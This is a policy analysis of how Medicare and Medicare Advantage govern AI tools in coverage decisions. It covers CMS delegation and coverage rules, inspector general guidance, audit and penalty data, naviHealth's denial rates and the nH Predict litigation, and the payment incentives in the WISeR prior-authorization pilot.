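CMS wrote the manual long before today's language models, and its examples of delegated functions do not include supplying software. CMS still lists the chapter in its index of current manuals. The chapter lets each insurer choose how to classify its suppliers, and insurers have some reason to count fewer of them as delegated entities, since each one means more contract terms to negotiate. Some insurers use broad language, however. UnitedHealth Group's *Delegated Entity Compliance Program* uses "vendor", "subcontractor" and the official terms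 interchangeably for firms that support its administration of benefits, access to care and other services.

Suppose the developer's model misreads an abbreviation and the vendor refuses 200 patients as a result. Whether or not the developer is a delegated entity, CMS can require the insurer to correct the refusals and can seek the vendor's records directly from the vendor. But if the developer is not a delegated entity, these rules do not require it to accept federal inspection, follow Medicare's instructions or submit to the insurer's monitoring. Unless the vendor negotiated access to the developer's test results, CMS and the insurer may have no contractual right to see them.

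Federal privacy law could still bind a developer that handles identifiable patient records, but it governs what happens to the data, not how well the model assesses a hip fracture. The insurer can always stop using the tool, but it may be unable to find out why the tool failed.

### Rules that apply to algorithms

The insurer's duties when making coverage decisions do not depend on how it classifies its suppliers. Under section 422.101, a Medicare Advantage plan must cover the same basic benefits as original Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly. The insurer must follow original Medicare's coverage criteria and can add its own only where those are not fully established. It must base any added criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature, and let the public read those criteria free of charge.

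Each decision must also consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. If the insurer expects to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, section 422.566 requires a doctor or other suitable health professional to review the case first. The reviewer needs expertise appropriate to the treatment, though not necessarily the same specialty as the patient's own doctor. The rule does not guarantee the reviewer enough time, so a doctor with four minutes per file could formally comply.

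Insurers asked whether these rules prevented them from using AI. CMS replied in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) that software could assist with coverage decisions, but that the insurer had to ensure the software followed all the rules for making them. An algorithm that decides coverage using a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history" does not comply.

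CMS illustrated this with software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The insurer can use the prediction for planning but not as the sole basis for ending payment. If the tool predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility, someone still has to reassess her before the insurer can issue a notice ending her coverage. If she files a fast appeal, the insurer has to prove that ending her coverage is correct.

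The insurer also cannot use software to apply criteria it has not published, or let AI change published criteria over time. In the hip-fracture example, if reviewers refuse everyone who scores above 70, that threshold is working as a coverage criterion, and the insurer would have to publish it and support it with clinical evidence. If the patient met Medicare's criteria for admission to the type of facility her doctor ordered, the insurer could not send her home instead, whatever her score.

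The contrast between a data set and an individual patient is harder to apply to language models. CMS seems to have had in mind tools that compare a patient with previous patients and predict an average outcome. A language model can read a patient's entire medical record and write a refusal letter that mentions her stairs, her medication and her daughter who lives nearby. The model has used her individual circumstances in one sense, but its judgement may still reflect years of overly strict refusals in its training data. A better test is therefore whether the record supports the refusal, rather than whether the letter contains personal details.

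CMS also told insurers to check, before adopting a tool, that it does not introduce or worsen bias. In late 2024 the agency proposed a regulation specifically about AI, which would have required insurers to provide equitable access to services whether a person or an automated system was involved. The final rule, issued in April 2025 under a new administration, did not include the proposal, and CMS left open whether it would return to the subject. The general coverage rules still applied to decisions made with AI.

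CMS proposed another large set of changes on 20 November 2026. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported proposed cuts to what insurers receive for good quality ratings. *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026) described further changes, including to provider networks, with separate timetables for 2028, 2029 and 2030. The existing rules on delegation and coverage remain in force unless CMS adopts a final rule that changes them.

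### The inspector general's advice

The Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for CMS's parent department, has given more detailed advice about AI in its compliance guidance for the industry, which Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Advantage* dates to 3 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but insurers have good reason to read it because the same office audits them and investigates fraud.

The inspector general repeats that insurers must consider each patient's circumstances. Bass, Berry & Sims' *From 1999 to Prime Time* quotes the inspector general's warning about tools that determine medical necessity "solely using an algorithm or software" that ignores those circumstances. According to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Releases New Medicare Advantage Compliance Program Guidance*, the inspector general also urges firms to "not only follow CMS's regulations but go beyond them" in supervising these decisions.

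Hinshaw & Culbertson's *The OIG Just Raised the Bar* describes steps an insurer could take. The insurer would keep an inventory of its algorithms and AI tools, test them for bias and for patterns of automatic refusal, and document that someone considered each patient individually. It would also audit samples of refusals and track the overturn rate, the share of appealed refusals that it or an independent reviewer reverses. If that rate passed a set level, the insurer would look for the cause.

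The overturn rate is a useful warning sign, but it does not directly measure whether refusals were correct for patients who never appealed. An insurer could have a low rate because its decisions are good, or because the patients with the strongest cases gave up. Auditing a random sample of refusals avoids this problem because the sample includes patients who did not appeal.

Hinshaw & Culbertson recommend that insurers check a supplier's experience, compliance programme and IT before delegating work to it. They say the contract should give the insurer audit rights, regular data and prompt notice of any government investigation, and they suggest quarterly audits for high-risk work. They would apply this oversight to every outside firm that performs work related to Medicare Advantage, even one that is not officially a delegated entity, and adjust it to the firm's function, access to data and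 effect on members.

This would bring many developers under some supervision without settling whether they meet the definition. But the guidance cannot make a developer sign anything, and a small vendor would still have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### What the audits found

CMS audits a selection of insurers each year. Its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, published in July 2026, describes the results for Medicare Advantage (Part C) and Medicare's drug plans (Part D). One of the report's lessons is titled "Delegation Does Not Transfer Accountability".

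The most serious of these problems was that delegated entities' decisions did not always follow Medicare's coverage requirements or the benefits in the insurer's approved plan. Companies processing claims also contributed to late payments and notices. When CMS introduced a new 65-day period for appeals, insurers and their delegated entities did not update all their systems consistently. Some letters extending the time for a decision gave no reason, and some letters dismissing a request omitted required information about how to challenge the dismissal.

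Most of these are ordinary administrative failures, but a patient who receives the wrong deadline may lose her chance to appeal, which is her main protection against a bad decision. The insurer is the only firm that can notice when two of its vendors are sending out different deadlines.

Other findings more closely resemble problems that AI could cause. In one case, a prior authorization system processed appeals incorrectly after a software update. Auditors also found coverage decisions based on only part of the available information about the patient. CMS advised insurers to give reviewers the complete clinical documents, to avoid refusing necessary care on the basis of "abbreviated summaries of medical records". The short summaries in the hip-fracture example could also lead to necessary care being refused.

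The report gives no figures for how often these failures occurred or how many involved AI. A bid protest (a formal challenge to the award of a government contract) also reduced the number of audits CMS could carry out that year, and the agency does not disclose how many it completed. The findings show what can go wrong with delegated work, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

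CMS used the quieter year to try new methods. In one audit it questioned the compliance officer about each area under review, including the supervision of delegated entities, instead of examining the compliance programme separately. It also stopped requiring a full second audit to confirm every correction. For simple matters, such as the wording of a letter, it accepted documents or an online demonstration, and the average time to close an audit fell from 219 days to 150. This lighter check seems sensible for letters but would be riskier for an AI tool, which can pass a demonstration on a few files and still make the same mistake on others.

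### Are the penalties large enough?

For 2025, CMS imposed 14 penalties for 18 violations, totalling about $1.54 million. Nine violations concerned errors in what members paid or in payments to providers. Six involved the annual limit on members' costs, two involved subsidies for people with low incomes, and one involved medicines that a plan rejected because of mistakes about eligibility. None of these categories covers refusals of treatment as medically unnecessary, so the penalties are little evidence of how CMS would punish an insurer whose AI tool refused too much care.

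CVS Health received the largest penalty, $753,805, followed by Centene with $380,785. The other twelve averaged about $34,000, less than the cost of two rehabilitation stays at $18,000 each, as in the example. UnitedHealth Group's penalty was $48,869.

If an insurer's vendor wrongly refuses 100 such stays in a year and no patient wins an appeal, the insurer avoids $1.8 million in payments, more than all 14 penalties combined. The saving would be smaller if patients won appeals or returned to hospital because they went home too soon. But the penalties are also uncertain, because CMS does not audit every insurer every year and will not find every violation.

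Suppose that properly supervising the vendor would take a small team to review refusals and test the software, at $500,000 a year. Only CVS Health's penalty exceeded that amount. An insurer that cared only about fines would have little reason to hire the team, even if it expected CMS to discover every failure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CMS because penalties depend partly on how many members a violation affected and how badly. A small penalty may therefore reflect a small failure, and a large-scale failure could bring a larger one. CMS also considers whether the insurer found the problem through its own monitoring and whether it promptly put things right for the affected members. This partly answers the worry that monitoring only creates evidence against the firm that does it.

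CMS can also take stronger action by stopping an insurer from enrolling new members, withholding payment for new enrolments or terminating its contract. For less serious compliance actions, it gives insurers points: one for a notice of noncompliance, three for a warning letter and six for a corrective action plan. If an insurer reaches 13 points on any one contract in the 12-month review period, federal regulations allow CMS to reject its application for a new contract or a larger service area. Two corrective action plans and one notice add up to 13 points. For an insurer planning to expand, a rejection could cost far more than a $34,000 penalty.

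These measures motivate insurers to supervise vendors only if insurers expect CMS to use them for vendors' failures. The enrolment suspensions that CMS lists for 2025 had other causes: spending too little of premium income on care, poor coordination with state Medicaid programmes, and financial weakness. Much larger sums depend on whether insurers report their members' illnesses accurately, since the government pays more for sicker members. According to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026), CMS estimates that a separate proposal on auditing those reports could recover about $9 billion in overpayments for each payment year. That is nearly 6,000 times the 2025 penalties, and it gives insurers a much stronger reason to check the diagnoses they submit than to check their vendors' refusals.

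Penalties as small as those for 2025 are therefore unlikely to make an insurer supervise an AI vendor more closely. Larger fines for wrongful refusals would help, but CMS would first have to find the refusals. Audits that sample cases nobody appealed would probably do more than a higher maximum fine, because an insurer can discount even a large penalty if it does not expect to get caught.

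## naviHealth: one contractor's decisions for several insurers

In June 2024 one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the requests for nursing-facility admission that 19 large Medicare Advantage insurers received. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, owns naviHealth, and some of UnitedHealth's competitors also hire naviHealth. Each insurer remains responsible to CMS for what naviHealth decides on its behalf. Members of UnitedHealth and Humana plans have sued over nH Predict, a naviHealth prediction tool. In June 2026 the inspector general published two studies comparing naviHealth's denials with those of other reviewers.

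### What naviHealth does

naviHealth manages post-acute care, the care that patients receive after leaving hospital. A skilled nursing facility provides short-term nursing and therapy. An inpatient rehabilitation facility provides more intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. A long-term care hospital treats people with several serious conditions, who stay more than 25 days on average. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, original Medicare paid an average of $16,000, $24,000 and $43,000 respectively for these stays in 2023.

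An insurer decides whether to pay for a patient's admission and, later, when to stop paying. nH Predict is best known for its part in the second decision. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in a 2023 series that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of millions of earlier patients. It then estimates what care the patient will need and how many days she will stay, and gives a target discharge date.

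Ross and Herman also reported that naviHealth expected its staff to keep stays within 3% of the projected length, and later within 1%. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Staff might still be free to exceed the projection for a patient who was recovering slowly, but such a tight target would give them a strong reason not to. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

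### Rising denials at UnitedHealthcare

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from Humana, CVS and UnitedHealthcare, which is UnitedHealth's insurance business. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold.

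UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the timing fits the suspicion that the tool caused the increase. But the company was also trying other software. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Committee minutes recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials, which they attributed to evidence the original reviewers had missed. If the minutes were right, some of the extra denials were correct. The pandemic also makes the years harder to compare, because some insurers temporarily relaxed their authorization rules.

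One document, a presentation from January 2022, connects nH Predict to admissions as well as length of stay. It describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient was still in hospital. The tool may therefore have influenced where some patients went.

The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report in an accusatory tone, but the denial rates come from the insurers' own data. The subcommittee considered the pattern troubling whether software or people had made the decisions. It recommended that CMS collect figures for each type of care and audit insurers whose denials rose sharply. It also wanted stronger rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers.

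### The two studies of June 2026

The inspector general's office (HHS OIG) then obtained data that CMS does not routinely collect. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities. Its companion, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the other two settings. Both studies examine requests that the 19 insurers or their contractors processed in June 2024. These insurers had 29.3 million members, 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

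The number of nursing-facility requests comes from *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026). The numbers for the other settings come from Dehoff's *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (2026), and the naviHealth figures for those settings come from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

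| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in June 2024 | 109,400 | 19,400 | 3,200 |
| Denied, all 19 insurers | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denied, requests processed by naviHealth | 14% | 68% | 73% |
| Share of denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Share of appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |

Insurers that reviewed nursing facility requests in-house denied 11% of them, and contractors other than naviHealth denied 9%. naviHealth handled roughly 54,700 requests that month. At the in-house rate, it would have issued about 1,600 fewer denials, assuming it received similar patients. UnitedHealth had 41,486 requests in total, so more than 12,000 of the requests naviHealth handled must have come from other insurers.

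naviHealth also had higher denial rates than in-house reviewers and other contractors for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, where it processed more than a third of requests. The three largest insurers stood out in these settings too:

| Insurer | Inpatient rehabilitation requests denied | Long-term care hospital requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
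| CVS Health | 51% | 80% |
| The 16 others combined | 41% | 42% |

Denial rates differed much more between insurers than between types of reviewer. Molina Healthcare denied 23% of its 591 requests for nursing facilities, whereas MHH Healthcare denied 0.4% of 242. Humana denied 13.5% and UnitedHealth 12.9%. Profit may explain part of the variation. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that for-profit plans denied 13% of requests and non-profit plans 8%. LeadingAge represents organisations that care for older people, so its members lose business when insurers deny admission.

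Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Some insurers told the inspector general that these patients could receive therapy in their own nursing homes, or were too impaired to benefit from daily therapy. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out that naviHealth's denial rate for nursing home residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers.

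Patients who won their appeals still had to wait for the decision. Nursing-facility appeals took an average of six days from request to decision, and 17% took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge. Patients often wait in a hospital bed, and KFF notes that many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge for their hospital stay.

HHS OIG wanted CMS to regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor that reviewed them. It also asked CMS to fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews of nursing-facility requests, and to find out why results differed so much between insurers, contractors and groups of patients. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject any of these recommendations. HHS OIG still lists the companion study's recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

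CMS has started a pilot to collect more detailed data this year and expects to require reporting from 2027, but KFF expects that the data won't be available for several years. According to KFF, the data will cover each plan and service. Unless the data also identify the contractor, they will not show whether one firm is responsible for high denial rates at several insurers.

Insurers' trade groups replied that the data were old and that their members had since removed millions of authorization requirements. That may have helped patients who need other kinds of care, but KFF found that 95% of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 were still in plans that require authorization for skilled nursing stays. The trade groups' argument that some review is needed is stronger. They cite an earlier inspector general's study, which estimated that original Medicare spent $5.7 billion in 2013 on inpatient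 rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary.

### How to read an overturn rate

Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. This rate does not show how often naviHealth was wrong overall, because it excludes denials that patients did not appeal.

Take 1,000 nursing-facility denials at the average rates for all 19 insurers. Patients appeal 180 of them, and insurers overturn 171 and uphold nine. Nobody has reviewed the other 820. Suppose, for now, that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The true number of mistakes then depends almost entirely on the 820:

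| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 171 (17%) |
| 13% | 278 (28%) |
| Half | 581 (58%) |
| All | 991 (99%) |

The figure of 13% comes from an earlier inspector general's review, which measured mistakes directly by comparing patients' files with Medicare's rules rather than relying on appeals. Investigators examined 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019 and estimated that about 13% were wrong (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The review covered many kinds of care, so the rate for nursing facilities could be higher or lower.

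Patients who appeal are probably not typical. They may have stronger cases, or a hospital whose staff know how to appeal. If so, the unappealed denials are less likely to be wrong than the appealed ones. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, or have no relative to do it for them.

An insurer may reverse a denial even if the first reviewer made no mistake. The hospital may have sent missing records with the appeal, so the first decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. The insurer may also want to avoid outside scrutiny. If it upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there hurts the insurer's quality rating. When few patients appeal, paying all of their claims may be cheaper than risking a lower rating.

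A low overturn rate does not necessarily mean that an insurer's first decisions were good, either. Humana overturned 14% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86%. Humana's first decisions may have been better, or it may have been less willing to change them. An insurer could also lower its rate without improving its decisions, by predicting which patients would appeal successfully and approving their requests from the start. In December 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The meeting summary does not show how the company meant to use the predictions.

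naviHealth's overturn rate of 97% is also only slightly above the average of 95%, so it does little to distinguish naviHealth from other reviewers. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and overturned the original decision in 99.7% of them, or all but about three of roughly 1,000. The average for the other insurers was still about 91%.

Even so, an insurer whose own staff reverse nearly all of a contractor's appealed denials has good reason to check a sample of the denials that were not appealed. If almost everyone who appeals succeeds, the first denial mainly screens out people who do not appeal. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports one explanation the inspector general offered for such reversals: a contractor and the insurer may follow different procedures or interpret Medicare's coverage rules differently. The insurer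 could correct either problem by instructing the contractor.

It has less financial reason to do so. Patients did not appeal about 11,000 of the nursing-facility denials from June 2024. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that in 2022 a nursing-facility stay cost original Medicare about $14,650 on average, and 30 days of home visits about $1,907. If all 11,000 patients had received those home visits instead, the insurers would have saved about $140 million in one month, about 90 times the penalties CMS imposed for all of 2025. This estimate is rough because insurers negotiate their own prices and many of the denials may have been correct.

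### A contractor's record is not an algorithm's

Both studies compare the firms that reviewed requests, and neither tested nH Predict. A firm's results depend on its software, its doctors, its training, its instructions from insurers and the patients whose requests it reviews. The high overturn rate therefore doesn't establish that "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong", although LeadingAge treats it as evidence of this.

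In the Lokken lawsuit, however, one of UnitedHealth's witnesses stated that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this. If this was also true in June 2024, naviHealth's highest denial rates, 68% and 73%, came from the two settings where it did not use the tool.

Humana's history also suggests that the contractor alone does not determine denial rates. Humana has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet it denied only 6.3% of nursing-facility requests in 2022, half of UnitedHealthcare's 12.6%, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. By June 2024 Humana's rate had more than doubled, while UnitedHealthcare's had barely changed. The comparison would depend on how much of Humana's work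 naviHealth did in each year.

The studies also deal only with admission. The lawsuits are mainly about patients who were already in a facility when the insurer stopped paying, allegedly because nH Predict had projected an earlier discharge. LeadingAge says a facility typically has to submit two to four further requests during a stay to keep payments going, and the inspector general did not count these. The 2022 presentation about placement suggests some overlap between the two decisions, but admission decisions could be accurate even if the tool led to patients being sent home too early, or the reverse.

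Testing the tool would require its projection for each patient, the reviewer's decision, and an independent judgement of when the patient was ready to leave. Knowing how often staff departed from the projection, and what happened to them when they did, would also help. HHS OIG plans to review a sample of case files on post-acute care, which could establish how many denials were wrong. The review would show the tool's influence only if the files include its projections.

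### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In the Minnesota case, former UnitedHealthcare members or their representatives sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny post-acute care. They want to represent other members in a class action.

Their complaint became known for alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They based this figure on the allegation that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time, before either the insurer or an administrative law judge. It is therefore an overturn rate, with all the problems described above. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If that were the appeal rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and we would know very little about the other 99,800 denials.

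In early 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them. The Medicare statute overrides state laws that regulate Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency, so that insurers follow one national set of standards. A patient therefore cannot use state insurance law to hold an insurer to a different standard for handling her claim.

Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied promise to carry out a contract in good faith. Both depend on the documents describing the coverage, in which UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. A court can decide whether the company did what it had told members without deciding what Medicare should cover. The judge later confirmed that the plaintiffs could rely only on breaches of those documents.

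This narrows the case to whether the plaintiffs can show that nH Predict took over work that the company had promised its staff would do. They do not have to prove that the tool was inaccurate, because using even a perfectly accurate one could breach that promise. If doctors really made the decisions, the company might have kept its promise even if the tool was very inaccurate.

UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle first whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused to split the case this way. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, a magistrate judge then decided what else the company had to disclose. UnitedHealth argued that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The magistrate judge replied that this was the question in dispute and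 left it to be decided later.

The company must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' judgement. It must also name the people who developed the tool and the members of the internal AI Review Board that oversaw it. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, and records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. Those records could show whether the reports about staff targets are true.

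The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because they are irrelevant to a claim about broken promises. The plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the tool and how staff used it, but they will have trouble testing its projections, so the case could end without anyone establishing whether it worked well.

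The two sides were still arguing about damages in August. One theory in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that every member overpaid, because a plan that replaces doctors with software is worth less than the plan UnitedHealthcare described. This theory suits a class action because the court would not have to decide whether each patient should have stayed longer. It would also compensate members who never needed post-acute care, and each member's loss might be small compared with the cost of a wrongly denied stay. The plaintiffs have an alternative theory based on losses from the broken promises themselves.

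On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, and their premiums depend on those bids. If the defence succeeded, CMS's approval of the price could block the overpayment theory even if CMS had known nothing about how the company used nH Predict. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had missed the deadline by more than a year. They also wanted to find out what the company had told regulators.

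No court had certified the class or ruled on the central factual dispute by then. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting class certification.

### When the insurer and the toolmaker are unrelated

UnitedHealth owns both the insurer and naviHealth, so it makes little difference to the group which of them pays. Humana does not own naviHealth. In December 2023 Humana members filed a similar proposed class action in a federal court in Kentucky, alleging that Humana used nH Predict to cut off their post-acute care. They sued Humana and not naviHealth, probably because Humana had promised them coverage.

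The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish how far Humana used predictive tools to deny care. It did find a Humana policy from August 2020 that treated outside firms differently from its own staff. Humana usually used "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", which implies software assisting a person. But under the policy, some contractors "may utilize Artificial Intelligence systems" in their services to Humana. The subcommittee thought this might give contractors more freedom to leave people out of decisions.

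If Humana loses, its contract with naviHealth will determine whether it can recover any of the money. To defend itself, Humana would also need help from naviHealth, a subsidiary of its largest competitor, because naviHealth knows how the tool works and what its staff did with the projections.

Humana can review its own members' denials and tell naviHealth to change how it handles them. But if a fault in the tool caused the denials, it may also affect patients at other insurers, whose files Humana cannot see. naviHealth can compare results across all its clients, though it may not want to publicise what it finds. CMS could make the same comparison if it collected the contractor's name with each request, as the inspector general recommended.

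## WISeR: Medicare hires AI firms to review treatment requests

When naviHealth refuses a request, the insurer that hired it has to answer to CMS. Since 1 January 2026, CMS has also hired firms directly to review requests for patients in original Medicare, where no insurer stands between the patient and the government. This pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), runs in six states until the end of 2031 and could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

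This makes CMS the deployer. It pays the firms a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request.

### Which treatments and which firms

In original Medicare, a doctor usually treats the patient first and then bills a claims contractor, a private company that processes Medicare's bills for one region. Only a few services have needed prior authorization, and WISeR adds more. The plan in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) included spinal steroid injections for pain, nerve stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and incontinence, fusion of the neck bones, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. CMS looked for treatments that are prone to fraud or often do little good, and tried to leave out any where a delay could put the patient at risk.

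A different firm reviews the requests in each state. Zyter covers Arizona, Genzeon covers New Jersey, Innovaccer covers Ohio and Virtix Health covers Washington. The other two firms Courthouse News lists, Cohere Health and Humata Health, cover Oklahoma and Texas.

Doctors and patients cannot opt out, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the firm check the bill before Medicare pays it. A firm normally has three days to decide on a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

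Software can compare the request and the medical records with Medicare's coverage rules and approve the treatment without human involvement. It cannot refuse on its own, because a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS doesn't prescribe a type of AI. Its request for applications mentions machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic", so one firm might use a language model and another a set of fixed rules.

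A refusal costs the firm more than an approval under this arrangement, which should discourage careless refusals. But the clinician works for the firm, which earns money from refusals, and could comply with the rule after a quick look at the file.

### How the firms earn their money

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which the agency revised in May 2026, contains the payment formula. For each refusal that stands, a firm receives:

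benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- The *benchmark* is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the treatment, leaving out the patient's own share.
- The *discount* is the proportion of claims for the treatment that the claims contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare was already making those savings.
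- The *quality multiplier* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as the firm's accuracy and speed.

The guide sets the firms' share at 25%, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has put it at up to 20%. Firms earn nothing for approving a request.

CMS cancels the firm's payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the firm approves it. It also cancels the payment if Medicare refuses the bill and the doctor or patient wins an appeal. If CMS has already paid the firm, it takes the money back.

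Suppose, using invented figures, that the benchmark for a back procedure is $4,000, the discount is 5% and the firm has the top quality score. Each refusal that stands earns the firm $4,000 × 0.95 × 0.25, or $950. Suppose also that the firm wrongly refuses 100 patients. Each refusal costs it $50 for clinicians' review, each challenge costs it another $150, and 90% of challenges succeed.

| Refusals challenged | Refusals overturned | Payments kept | Firm's costs | Firm's gain |
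|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $95,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 | 9 | $86,450 | $6,500 | $79,950 |
| 50 | 45 | $52,250 | $12,500 | $39,750 |
| 90 | 81 | $18,050 | $18,500 | −$450 |
| 100 | 90 | $9,500 | $20,000 | −$10,500 |

The firm loses money only if doctors and patients challenge about nine in ten of its mistakes. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 18% of nursing-facility denials in June 2024. At that rate the firm would gain about $72,000. Challenges may be more common in WISeR because resubmitting a request is easier than filing an appeal.

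Wrongful refusals are profitable here because the firm loses little more than its payment when a patient wins an appeal. Under the guide, the firm only gives back what it earned from the overturned refusal, though the Congressional Research Service describes "financial penalties" in such cases.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the payment design gives firms a reason to decide correctly the first time, because a firm gets one payment per patient for a treatment, however often it refuses, and has to cover the cost of every resubmission. That is true if the doctor persists, but the firm has no resubmissions to pay for if the doctor gives up after the first refusal.

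CMS also audits the firms' decisions, and a firm that refuses too many patients should get a lower quality score. But the worst score cuts its pay by only a tenth. In the example, a firm with the top score earns $950,000 for 1,000 correct refusals. If it adds 200 wrongful refusals that nobody challenges and drops to the bottom score, it earns 1,200 × $855, or $1,026,000. The stronger deterrent is CMS's power to withhold payment altogether or remove the firm from the pilot.

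The 120-day limit creates another problem, because Medicare can pay a firm for avoiding a treatment that Medicare later pays for anyway. Suppose a firm refuses an injection on 1 March. The patient gives up, comes back in August in worse pain, and gets approval. Under the guide's conditions, that approval comes too late to cancel the firm's payment for the first refusal.

CMS also doesn't subtract the cost of other treatment from the saving on which it bases the firm's share. A patient who cannot have the injection may need more painkillers or an operation, which Medicare also pays for. Under the request for applications, CMS may monitor such substitutions when it measures quality.

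### How Medicare pays its other contractors

The ordinary claims contractors have no such stake in the result. CMS pays them for what their reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They therefore gain nothing by refusing a bill, but they also gain nothing by finding waste, which is why CMS wanted to try something else.

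Medicare pays one other group of contractors, the recovery auditors, a share of the overpayments they recover. But they work only after Medicare has paid the bill, so their mistakes cost doctors and hospitals money but do not stop patients from getting treatment.

CMS has reasonable evidence that prior authorization itself can save money. It reports in its request for applications that Medicare spent $51 million on five outpatient procedures in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023, partly because of prior authorization. An evaluation of a similar programme for repeated ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. But the ordinary claims contractors reviewed requests under those programmes, so the results support asking for approval in advance but don't show that it is safe to pay reviewers for refusals.

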